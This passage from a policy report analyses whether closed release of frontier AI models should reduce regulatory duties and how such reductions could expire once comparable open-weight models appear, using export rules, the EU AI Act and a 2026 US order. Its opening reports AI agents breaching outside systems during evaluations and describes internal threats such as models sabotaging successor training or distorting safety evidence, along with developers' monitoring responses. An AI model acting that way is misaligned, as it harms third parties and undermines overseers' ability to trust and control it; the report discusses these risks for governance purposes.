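A model can do harm before any customer has used it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was an unreleased OpenAI model, and Axios reports that Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Closed release could not have prevented these breaches, because the developers already had the models, and neither could the existence of an equivalent open model.

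The notation for the benefit of closed release shows why such risks should be outside the credit altogether. Split the total risk into misuse by outsiders, $M$, and harm that starts inside the developer, $I(m)$. If the internal harm is the same however the developer later releases the model, then

$$B(A) = [M(A + m_{\text{open}}) + I(m)] - [M(A + m_{\text{closed}}) + I(m)].$$

The two internal terms cancel because keeping the weights private does not reduce $I(m)$. Closed release was therefore never a reason to waive the duties that address $I(m)$. When an open model $o$ arrives, $B$ falls towards zero but $I(m)$ does not change, so the arrival is no reason to drop those duties either.

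The framework by Tse and colleagues also supports the assumption. They leave out loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a model, because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. If opening a model does not add to this danger, keeping it closed does not justify lighter regulation of that risk.

An escaped copy of $m$ may matter less when anybody can run $o$, since criminals could already be running a similar agent. But much of the internal danger comes from the model's position, which an outside copy does not share. Anthropic is concerned about systems that its staff use so widely that the systems could sabotage the training of their successors or distort the evidence about their safety. A stranger's copy of GLM-5.3 has no access to Anthropic's training code. According to an earlier entry in the policy's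 change log, from May 2025, the threat from automated AI research likewise generally involves sabotage from within and does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

OpenAI likewise lists separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, which act against their developer's intentions. It relies on refusals, monitoring and access limits to guard against malicious users. For misaligned models, it looks for evidence that the model cannot cause severe harm alone, follows instructions reliably, or cannot act without effective oversight. A comparable open model weakens the case only for the safeguards against malicious users. The company's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* also distinguishes between research, internal deployment and external deployment.

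The internal safeguards can be expensive, which is a practical reason to keep them in law. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now monitors training and evaluation runs in which its more capable models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers. If a rival's open release ended the whole designation, a company under commercial pressure could save money by dropping these safeguards, even though the release had not reduced the danger they protect against.

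## Existing rules that loosen when an equivalent is freely available

Under several existing rules, duties can end when a restricted technology becomes available elsewhere or falls behind newer versions. None grants a reduced designation for closed release, but they show which events or findings lawmakers have chosen as grounds for ending a duty.

| Rule | What loosens it | Who decides | Does an open equivalent count? |
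|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025) | A better open model raises the compute threshold | The company, using official guidance, or the Commerce Department | Yes, through an estimate of training compute |
| US foreign availability rules (since 1979) | A comparable product from abroad | The Commerce Secretary, though the President can delay | Yes, if it comes from outside the United States |
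| EU AI Act (2024) | New reasons after a designation, or a changed threshold | The European Commission | Not by itself |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Reportedly, falling behind the state of the art | The director of the National Security Agency | Reportedly not; a better closed model is enough |

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The closest precedent is the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, published it on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of the rule dealt with AI chips, but it also required a licence to send a closed model's weights abroad if training had used 10^26 operations or more.

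Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories did not need the licence for most destinations if they stored the weights securely. Most other companies could expect to be refused a licence. Selling access through an API needed no licence, so the rule mainly affected companies that wanted to keep the weights in a foreign data centre or give them to a foreign customer.

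The rule exempted any model whose weights were already public and any closed model less powerful than the best public one. The bureau wanted to spare closed developers some of the cost, and it reasoned that anyone who could download the best open model would have "no incentive to divert" the weights of a weaker closed model. That is mostly right, though a thief might still want a closed model that was weaker overall but better at one dangerous task.

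Note 2 to the rule's entry on model weights applied this reasoning by exempting a closed model if its training took fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable "as the most advanced artificial intelligence model that has been 'published'". The note defined capability as aggregate performance on widely used benchmarks and based the threshold on the most efficient published training methods.

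Write $C$ for the operations that went into the closed model, and $N$ for the operations it would take to match the best open model by published methods. The weights needed a licence only if

$$C \geq \max(10^{26}, N).$$

In January 2025 the bureau knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it set the initial threshold there. A capable enough open release would raise the threshold $N$ above 10^26, and closed models below the new threshold would no longer need a licence. This is the option of ending the designation, because it removes the licence requirement entirely for those models.

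Better training methods could not lower $N$ again, because the note says that the number "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". Otherwise, a company might have built a data centre abroad for an exempt model and found a year later that the model needed a licence.

### How a company would have classified its model

The company would start by counting the operations used in training. For a simple network, the rule's method gives six operations per parameter for each token of training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. The total includes fine-tuning but not collecting and selecting the data.

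Training on another model's output could raise the count. If more than a tenth of the operations used unpublished data from a single model, the company had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If that model's weights were private, it also had to add the operations spent on training it. Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations, 15% of them on unpublished output from a closed model that had taken 5 × 10^25 to train. The total would be at least 1.3 × 10^26, so the new model would cross the threshold. This provision would also cover distillation from a competitor's model, although the company would probably have to guess how much computing the competitor had used.

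The rule was looser for a company that started from published weights. Its private version stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of $N$.

If the model was still over 10^26, the company would turn to Note 2. It could classify the model itself by relying on the bureau's guidance, or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI). Otherwise it could ask the bureau for a ruling, which was the only option under the note if the government had published neither guidance nor opinions.

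CAISI's later assessments show what such an opinion might have contained. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about level with GPT-5.2, which establishes which closed model the open one had matched. But the company would also need an estimate of $N$, which CAISI's comparison did not provide.

The wording also left open how to combine benchmark scores. The section on classification requests, reproduced in AGORA's archive copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), refers to an "average" of widely used benchmarks, while Note 2 uses "aggregate". In an average, a high mathematics score can make up for a low hacking score. An average made up mostly of coding tests would rate Kimi K3.1 Pro almost level with the closed Claude Opus 5.5, and so help to raise the threshold, even if Moonshot's removal of hacking data had left Kimi a poor substitute for someone planning an attack.

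### A capability comparison carried out in compute

According to the bureau's explanation of the rule, a closed model is exempt if it is less capable than the best open one. The binding note uses capability only to identify the best open model, then uses compute to decide whether each closed model is exempt, so the two tests can give different results for the same model.

As an invented example, suppose the best open model scores 60 on the benchmarks and $N$ is 3 × 10^26.

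| Closed model | Operations | Score | Stronger than the best open model? | Licence under Note 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^26 | 55 | No | No |
| B | 2 × 10^26 | 70 | Yes | No |
| C | 5 × 10^26 | 55 | No | Yes |
| D | 5 × 10^26 | 70 | Yes | Yes |

The note gives the intended answer for models A and D, but not for B and C. No downloadable model is as good as B, yet B needs no licence because its developer found a more efficient private method. Model C needs a licence because its developer wasted computing power, even though a better model is freely available.

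Efficient open models cause a larger problem. If published methods could match the best open model with only 10^25 operations, $N$ would fall below the fixed minimum, so the threshold would stay at 10^26. All four closed models would then need a licence, including the two that are weaker than the best open model.

This was a realistic possibility from the start. Five days after the rule appeared, DeepSeek released R1 and a paper describing its methods. R1 performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, but Epoch AI estimates that its training took only a twenty-fifth of 10^26 operations, so its release would not have moved the threshold.

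The exclusion therefore loosens least when open developers are most efficient, even though efficiency is one of the main reasons open models catch up. An open developer could have the opposite effect by publishing a strong model but keeping its methods secret. If outsiders could match the model only with older, wasteful methods, $N$ would be high and more closed models would qualify for the exclusion.

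The bureau chose compute because it is easy to count, tends to rise with performance, and is budgeted before training starts. It accepted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them. Compute is a reasonable way to decide which models deserve attention, but a poor way to decide whether one model can replace another.

### Publication as a way out

A developer could also avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights online, even though sending them privately to one data centre in Brazil could require a licence. The data-centre guidelines in the AGORA copy end with an exemption for "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

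The bureau defended the exemption as right for now. It judged that the economic and research benefits of open models outweighed their risks, partly because the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and it planned to keep watching. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to avoid a licence. Still, the clause puts no duty on whoever makes the release that triggers it, which matters to anyone reusing the wording.

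The rule's chip limits loosened on a fixed schedule instead. The schedule raised the limit on how much computing power approved foreign data-centre companies could hold in each country eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. The bureau set these limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. A schedule avoids arguments about whether two models are comparable, but the bureau had to predict those needs almost three years ahead.

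### The withdrawal of the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had put in a second tier. It did not mention the exclusion for overtaken closed models, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the exclusion was a bad idea.

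The announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were not. It also concluded that Commerce's decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reported in its mid-year review that Commerce had not formally repealed the rule.

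Commerce had trouble settling on a replacement. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The new chip rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it restored earlier licence requirements for some groups of countries and added five more countries, with an exclusion for companies based in the United States.

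An investment newsletter reported the formal repeal on 2 December. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) describes the same exclusion for American companies in five countries, so the repeal was very probably part of the November rule. If so, the Diffusion Rule was law for 22 months without anyone having to obey its controls on weights. Nobody learned whether companies could apply Note 2, or how officials would have answered a disputed request.

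### Foreign availability in export law

The idea behind Note 2 goes back at least to the Cold War, when American manufacturers complained that export controls kept them out of markets where foreign competitors were selling the same goods. The Export Administration Act of 1979 made this "foreign availability" a formal ground for lifting a control. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 replaced most of that law but kept the general principle that controls imposed by one country work less well on goods that are widely available abroad. The detailed test for foreign availability remains in Part 768 of the export regulations.

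Under that test, a product has foreign availability if buyers in the restricted country can actually get a comparable one from a source outside the United States, in large enough quantities to make the American control ineffective. To compare quality, officials look at what the product does, how it works, how well it performs and how long it lasts. They can also consider anything else that matters to the purpose of the control.

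Open weights pass parts of this test easily. One published copy is enough for everyone, so quantity is hardly an issue, and anyone with an internet connection can usually get the file. The argument would be about whether the quality is comparable. The regulations tie quality to the purpose of the control, which helps with the problem of general benchmarks. If the purpose is to keep hostile actors from getting a model that can write exploits, an open model with good mathematics scores and weak hacking skills is not comparable.

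The requirement for a foreign source fits AI less well. It made sense for machines that an American company had to ship, because the US government could still control the American supply. With AI models, GLM-5.3 would count because Z.AI is Chinese and Amazon's Ergo would not, although a foreign attacker can download either.

A company or an industry advisory committee starts the procedure by submitting evidence. The bureau publishes a notice, gathers more information and consults other departments. The Commerce Secretary then has about four months to decide. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the control normally ends. But the President can keep it in place on national security grounds while the government tries to persuade the supplying country to restrict its own exports. The negotiations can last up to 18 months, and if they fail, the control must end.

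That delay gives governments a chance to restore the control's effect through diplomacy. Once a model's weights are published, that chance has mostly passed, because no agreement with Beijing could remove GLM-5.3 from private machines. An agreement might still prevent the next release.

The best-known use of the procedure was for personal computers. IBM introduced its PC AT in August 1984, and manufacturers in Taiwan and elsewhere were soon selling copies. On 18 July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that the United States would lift its controls on sales of this class of computer to the Soviet bloc. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney opposed the decision. More powerful machines stayed under control. A regulator today could similarly relax the duties on a closed model once open-weight models have caught up with it, and keep the duties on its successor.

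Almost five years passed between the launch of the AT and the end of the control, so a few months of paperwork made little difference. The same delay matters a great deal for AI models, because the four months allowed for a decision are as long as the shortest estimates of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking. If a company had applied when GLM-5.3 came out in late August 2026, it could have waited until late December for an answer.

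The procedure probably would not have applied to the Diffusion Rule anyway. Part 768 covers controls imposed for national security as the export regulations define it, but the bureau had listed model weights under regional stability and anti-terrorism. Without Note 2, a closed developer would have had no formal right to argue that an open model had made the control pointless.

### The EU's AI Act

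The EU's rules let a model leave the systemic-risk category, but they do not treat an open equivalent as a reason in itself. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the systemic-risk duties apply.

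The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition without changing, because newer models have overtaken it. A provider releasing a model in December 2026 that was only as good as Opus 4.6 could reasonably argue that it lacked high-impact capabilities. The argument would depend on how far the model trailed the best ones, whether those were open or closed.

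The presumption based on compute does not weaken in the same way, because the number of operations used to train a model never falls. A provider has to persuade the Commission that the presumption is wrong for its model.

The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision, including after an alert from its scientific panel. Article 52 lets the provider of a model designated this way request a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision. The provider must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The article has no equivalent procedure for models that entered the category through the compute presumption.

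An open model that appeared after the designation would be a new fact, but it is less clear whether it would help. The Commission reassesses the designated model against the criteria in Annex XIII, none of which covers what people could download instead. The criteria include the model's size, its training data and compute, its benchmark results, and how many people use it. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU market if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

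An open equivalent could still matter indirectly. If customers left for the free model, the closed one would have fewer users. If the open model was part of a general advance, the closed model's benchmark results would look less impressive. But a closed model could lose its whole lead over open ones and still keep its designation because so many businesses depended on it. That outcome is defensible, since a failure in a widely used service can do harm whether or not hackers have an open alternative.

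The six-month wait falls within AISI's range for the hacking lag, so an open equivalent could arrive before the provider can request a reassessment. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The wait does protect the Commission from a new request after every open release, and the "new reasons" requirement stops a provider from repeating a failed argument.

The Commission can change the rules for all models at once. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament or the member states' governments in the Council can block a change.

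Whether the threshold should rise or fall is unclear. If the best models use far more than 10^25 operations, raising it would remove older models and keep the category for the frontier. But if developers can build dangerous models with less computing, the threshold should fall. R1 was trained with well under 10^25 operations, so the Commission would have had to designate it by a separate decision.

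The amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, known as the Digital Omnibus, were mainly about postponing duties for high-risk AI systems. They included no exemption for closed models with open equivalents and no change to the reassessment procedure. There is also little practice to learn from, because the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and the Commission's power to fine providers of these models began only a year later.

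### The US order of June 2026

Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, a model's hacking ability determines whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order directs several departments to build a classified benchmarking process and set the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets it, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. Developers can ask whether a model still in development meets the threshold.

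The order does not specify how a model stops being covered. It does not mention open equivalents or require that a covered model be state of the art. Officials must "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, so they can presumably raise the threshold over time. But the process is classified, so a developer cannot predict when its model would fall below the threshold.

The order also called for a voluntary review framework within 60 days. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, added that the White House would not say who had seen it. Everything known about its scope comes from press reports.

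The most detailed report is Ramkumar's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, which followed a meeting with company executives on 4 August. According to the article, the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity skills, as measured by benchmarks, and open models from American companies are exempt. Ramkumar's unnamed sources expected the review to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but said it might not cover SpaceX and Meta. They also warned that companies and the White House could disagree about what "state of the art" means.

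POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) separately reported the exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. The exemption is fairly credible because two news organisations gave similar accounts, but they may have relied on some of the same people, and neither published the wording.

The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no later publication is known. By then a coalition from the left and right was asking for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview it gave big companies. Smaller developers therefore had to rely on news reports to learn whether the rules applied to them.

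### How a state-of-the-art test drops older models

If the reports are right, the framework in effect stops applying to a model once newer ones surpass it by enough, because a model counts as state of the art only in comparison with the best models of its time.

For example, suppose officials treated a closed model as state of the art if it scored within 20 points of the best closed model on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits. The 20-point cutoff is invented, and the real benchmarks are classified. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, so both would be covered. By mid-June Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which scored 78% by Z.AI's figures. GPT-5.5 would then be 37 points behind and no longer state of the art.

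But no open model reached GPT-5.5's score until GLM-5.3 did in late August. So for more than two months, GPT-5.5's level of ability would have counted as no longer worth reviewing under the test, even though only closed models had it.

This would make little difference to GPT-5.5, because the review takes place before release, but it would matter for the next company to build a model at that level. A closed model that scored 41% in July would have skipped the review despite being better at writing exploits than any model people could download. Meta and SpaceX could be in this position if, as Ramkumar's sources suggested, their models are not strong enough to be covered.

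The opposite mistake is possible when closed models stop improving. Without Mythos 5, Mythos Preview would still have been state of the art in late August, when GLM-5.3 roughly matched it. A new closed model at the same level would have needed a review, even though an open model with similar exploit-writing ability was already free to download. The review might still be worthwhile for other reasons, but the test would not have taken the open model into account.

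A state-of-the-art test is simple to run, and it helps limited government staff focus on the models most likely to have new abilities. But it does not measure whether closed release still protects anything. Officials would have to compare the model with the best open one to find that out.

The exemption for open models goes further than the one in the Diffusion Rule, which at least used the strongest open model to set its threshold. According to the reports, this review doesn't cover open models at all. An American company with a state-of-the-art hacking model could avoid the review by publishing the weights, which would also remove every control it had over the model's use.

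The review is voluntary, but companies seem to take it seriously. Ramkumar reported that industry executives considered bypassing it risky, especially if safety concerns emerged afterwards, and that OpenAI had delayed its latest models while the administration finished the framework. An exemption could therefore have some commercial value.

Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet have the advanced capabilities of the leading American models. That was fair in early August, when the best open score on ExploitBench was Kimi K3's 32%, but by the end of the month Z.AI had published GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. American open models remain further behind, so the exemption may not yet have applied to a state-of-the-art American model. It would apply as soon as an American developer caught up and published its model.

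## How an expiry clause for designations could work

Anthropic could not have worked out in February 2026, under any of these rules, when a lighter designation for Opus 4.6 would end. A government can also decide such questions case by case. In June 2026 the United States lifted its export restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after 18 days, in a letter from the Commerce Secretary to Anthropic. No company could have planned for that. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

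An expiry clause would state in advance what ends a designation or a reduction in one. This expiry trigger could be a date, a rise in the best open model's score, an official finding or a request from the developer.

### Four possible triggers

The simplest trigger is a fixed term, under which the reduction ends on a set date unless the developer shows that no comparable open model exists and the regulator renews it. This design is the report's own, since no known proposal applies a renewable term to closed release. Its weakness is that the regulator has to choose the length of the term before anyone knows when a comparable open model will arrive.

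A moving threshold would limit the reduction to closed models that are better than the best open one, so each stronger open release would raise the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule included a version of this idea based on training compute. The example further on uses a test score instead, an invented change that avoids some of the odd results of the rule's version.

An expiry clause based on an evaluator's finding would end the reduction when a public body declares that a comparable open model exists. The classified benchmarking process under the US order of June 2026, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes, provides some of what this clause would need. But the process measures how dangerous a model is, and a comparability finding would also require measuring the best open model.

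Another option is to assign comparability findings to the standards body that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, it would resemble FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal oversight. It would write test protocols and work with federal agencies and national laboratories to run the tests. Hassabis's plan does not include comparability findings, but they would need much the same staff and equipment.

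The European Commission's *Article 52* is the clearest published example of a petition process. It lets a provider ask for a reassessment six months after the Commission designates its model. A petition requires public criteria, because a company can hardly prove that it no longer meets a secret test like the American one.

A developer will also petition only for fewer duties. Anthropic would have had no reason to tell a regulator that GLM-5.2 had undermined Anthropic's waiver. Somebody else must therefore be able to start a review that could end a reduction in duties. The EU's scientific panel can already prompt a designation by sending the Commission an alert, and a regulator could let a similar panel challenge a reduction.

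### When an open model counts as comparable

All four designs need a test of comparability. Even the fixed term needs one, because the regulator has to decide whether to renew the designation. Commey defines an adequate substitute relative to a particular capability, group of users and period.

A regulator could turn this into a rule. An open-weight model $o$ is comparable to a closed model $m$ for a given use if

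$$S(o^*) \geq S(m) - \delta$$

and the people who worry the regulator can afford to run it. Here $S$ is the score on tests of that use, $o^*$ is the open model after any changes that those people could realistically make, and $\delta$ is how far it may fall short. The formula is a construction, and each part of it involves a choice.

The tests should cover the use the regulator had in mind when it granted the credit. For Opus 4.6, that would mean separate findings for short hacking tasks, long attacks and biology. Separate findings take more work than a single average, but in an average, strength in one area could hide weakness in another.

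The closed model's score should come from a version without its outer safeguards, as in CAISI's tests. Otherwise, a weak open model could appear to match a strong closed one that had refused to answer.

The margin has to be larger than the noise in the tests. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's full assessment and 24% in the joint evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI. With a two-point margin, a finding could depend on which official score the regulator used.

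CAISI's capability scale would be a better basis for the margin than percentage points. With a margin of 70 points on that scale, an open model could qualify if it solved 40% of the tasks that the closed model solved half the time.

Some results will still be inconclusive. Suppose the margin is five points and the open model scores two points lower than the closed one, with an uncertainty range from eight points lower to four points higher. The true difference could be on either side of the margin, so the clause needs a default for such cases.

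The hardest choice is how much further training to allow for when assessing an open model. Tse and colleagues argue that assessors should judge the model by what a well-resourced group could make it do through fine-tuning. They note that ordinary testing gives only a lower bound on what the weights can do. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 left its built-in refusals in place, so they may have underestimated $o^*$, as AISI thinks its own tests did.

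But the rule can't count everything that further training might achieve. If it counted further training on the scale that turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 might have qualified on its release day as comparable to far stronger closed models.

Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups who could misuse open weights: ordinary users with ready-made jailbreaks, skilled developers with a single server, professional teams that can retrain a whole model, and actors with resources like those of an AI developer. The professional team is a sensible limit for the evaluator's tests, because it can post its altered version for others to download. A version that takes a developer's resources to make should count as a new model, which the evaluator can test when it appears. The drawback is that the evaluator must do some retraining itself, which takes time and computing power.

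Affordability determines when a model becomes a substitute for a particular group. In Commey's model, when people need several things at once, access begins only when they have the last of them:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{weights}}, T_{\text{hardware}}, T_{\text{tools}}).$$

The date may be the day the weights appear for a state agency with its own data centre, but for a small criminal group that wants to use a model as large as Kimi K3, it may be the day a hosting company offers the model without checking what customers do with it. GLM-5.2 would pass on cost for almost anyone who could use a hosting company, since AISI put the price of a long simulated attack at about $46. A model should fail on cost only if the group can neither buy the hardware nor rent it with enough privacy.

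### Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 under each design

Suppose a regulator gave Opus 4.6 a reduced designation on its release date, 5 February 2026 (*Over eight months of progress in two*), and accepted no petitions for six months. Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights 131 days later, on 16 June. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. AISI's study, which reached the same conclusion about short hacking tasks, was out by 20 July, when Clark discussed it.

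| Design | Test | Date of effect | Days after designation | Days after GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term of six months | None, unless renewed | 5 August 2026 | 181 | 50 |
| Fixed term of one year | None, unless renewed | 5 February 2027 | 365 | 234 |
| Moving threshold | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 16 June 2026 at the earliest | 131 | 0 |
| Moving threshold | CAISI's overall score | GLM-5.2 has no effect | – | – |
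| Evaluator's finding | Short hacking tasks | 17 July 2026 | 162 | 31 |
| Evaluator's finding | Simulated network | 27 July 2026, because of Kimi K3 | 172 | 41 |
| Petition, when filed | Short hacking tasks | 5 August 2026 at the earliest | 181 | 50 |
| Petition, if decided in four months | Short hacking tasks | 5 December 2026 | 303 | 172 |

With the moving threshold, the choice of test can determine when the reduction ends. On the index that yaroslavvb used, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was GPT-5.4, which came out in March. Opus 4.6 must therefore have scored lower than GLM-5.2, and the reduction would have ended as soon as the index included GLM-5.2. On CAISI's overall scale, GLM-5.2 was level only with the older GPT-5.2, so the reduction would have continued. Neither general score shows how good GLM-5.2 is at hacking, and Z.AI published no hacking scores, so a threshold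 based on hacking would have had to wait for the official tests. That makes it little faster than an evaluator's finding.

In UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps in ten runs on the simulated network. With the same token limit, GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and Kimi K3 averaged 17. A one-step difference means little over so few runs, but K3 also completed the attack once, which Opus 4.6 had not. K3 is the first open model known to have matched Opus 4.6 on this test, less than six months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

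Because UK AISI and CAISI published K3's results before its weights were due, a regulator could have made the finding in advance and let it take effect on the day the weights came out. The credit for long attacks would then have ended ten days after the credit for short tasks. These tests would not have ended a credit for keeping biological capabilities closed.

A six-month term looks good here partly because it happened to end soon after the match. A four-month term could have done worse. It would have ended on 5 June, before GLM-5.2 came out, and the regulator would have had good reason to renew it until 5 October. The credit would then have lasted 111 days after GLM-5.2's release, compared with 50 under the six-month term. If matches arrive at random times, a credit lasts half a term too long on average, so shorter terms should still do better over many models.

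A one-year term would clearly have been too long. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro had already passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index by the time Moonshot published the model's weights in November. GPT-6 Astra is far newer than Opus 4.6, which would have kept its lighter designation for another three months under a one-year term.

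The petition would have been slowest. The EU sets no deadline for answering one, so the table uses the four months that American export law allows for a decision on foreign availability. By December, Anthropic had replaced the model several times and would still have been waiting for a ruling.

The best arrangement for this case would combine a six-month term with an evaluator who can end the credit sooner. The evaluator would have gained only 19 days for short hacking tasks, which alone would hardly justify the expense of a new procedure. But the regulator would need the same tests to decide on renewal, and an early finding matters more when an open model catches up within two or three months. A petition would still be useful for appealing a mistaken finding.

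If the six-month wait also applied to the evaluator, this advantage would disappear. The fixed term, the finding and the petition would all have the same earliest date, 5 August. A waiting period makes sense for developers, who might otherwise file after every open release, but there is little reason to make the evaluator wait.

### Wrong findings

A regulator who relied on Z.AI's own claims about coding could easily have wrongly declared a match in June, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Science tests could have misled the regulator too, because GLM-5.2's slight lead over Opus 4.8 on GPQA-Diamond was smaller than the standard error of either score.

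Tests can also underestimate a model, often because of how they are set up, as in the Japanese institute's first test of GLM-5.3. CAISI had a milder version of this problem in mathematics, where GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.AI recommended.

The regulator could require each evaluator to reproduce one of the open developer's published scores first, as CAISI did, and to include at least one private test. It could also use two evaluators. Staff time would be the main cost, since ten network runs with GLM-5.2 would cost about $460 in computing at the advertised price.

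With two evaluators, the regulator has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose their errors are independent, and each wrongly reports a match 10% of the time and misses a real match 20% of the time.

| Rule | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| Either evaluator is enough | 19% | 4% |
| Both must agree | 1% | 36% |

The number of evaluators who must find a match should depend on what the finding does. One should be enough to restore a waived duty such as incident reporting, because a false match gives the developer some extra paperwork. Both should have to agree before the developer can stop blocking certain requests, because a false match would remove a protection that still works. For the same reasons, an undecided result should count as a match when the finding would restore a duty and as no match when it would drop one.

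Developers would dislike this because, in unclear cases, a company could have its waived duties reimposed without being relieved of any others. Real evaluators also share benchmarks and make some of the same mistakes, so a second evaluator would help less than the table suggests.

### Late findings

CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2 and another nine to publish. A total of 31 days is quick for a government, but it is almost a quarter of the 131 days that Opus 4.6 stayed ahead on short tasks.

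Evaluators can save time by testing a model before its weights come out, as UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. Moonshot gave them a similar chance with K3.1 Pro, which it announced 12 days before the weights were due. Early results are less reliable, though. K3's hosting arrangements limited the institutes to a few tests, and a developer could publish weights that differ from the hosted version. An early finding should be provisional until the evaluator has checked the published weights. Early testing of GLM-5.2 would have required Z.AI's cooperation, because the model's weights were public from the first day.

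Legal procedure can cause longer delays than testing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that American rulemaking will not keep up with improvements in algorithms. An agency would probably have to publish new criteria for public comment, and significant rules also go to the White House's regulatory office for review. If every change in the best open model required a new rule, the next open model could be released before the agency had finished.

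The agency could go through that process once, for a rule that names the dangerous use, the margin and the procedure, and let the evaluator choose the tests. It would then not need a new rule to replace a benchmark that is no longer useful. However, companies would not know exactly which tests their models will face, and there would probably be more lawsuits over the evaluator's choices.

### Open releases that change a developer's duties

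If a comparable open model ended a closed developer's duties, the developer could end them by releasing such a model itself. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, for example, almost matched its closed o3 on a biology test. Under a clause that counted nearly equal performance as comparable, OpenAI could have argued that releasing gpt-oss-120b had made the biological duties on o3 pointless.

The regulator could refuse to count an open model as a reason to drop a developer's duties if the model came from that developer, its affiliates or a company it finances. The same model should still end any reduction in those duties, so that publishing it could only add to them. The refusal would sometimes keep a duty that no longer prevents anything, because attackers can use the open model no matter who published it. The regulator would also have to investigate investments and licensing deals.

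A rival's release can also give a closed developer new duties without warning. A notice period would help. With 60 days' notice after CAISI's publication, Anthropic's waived duties would have returned on 15 September. But the credit would then have lasted for 91 days after GLM-5.2 came out, longer than under a plain six-month term.

### Closed models that change

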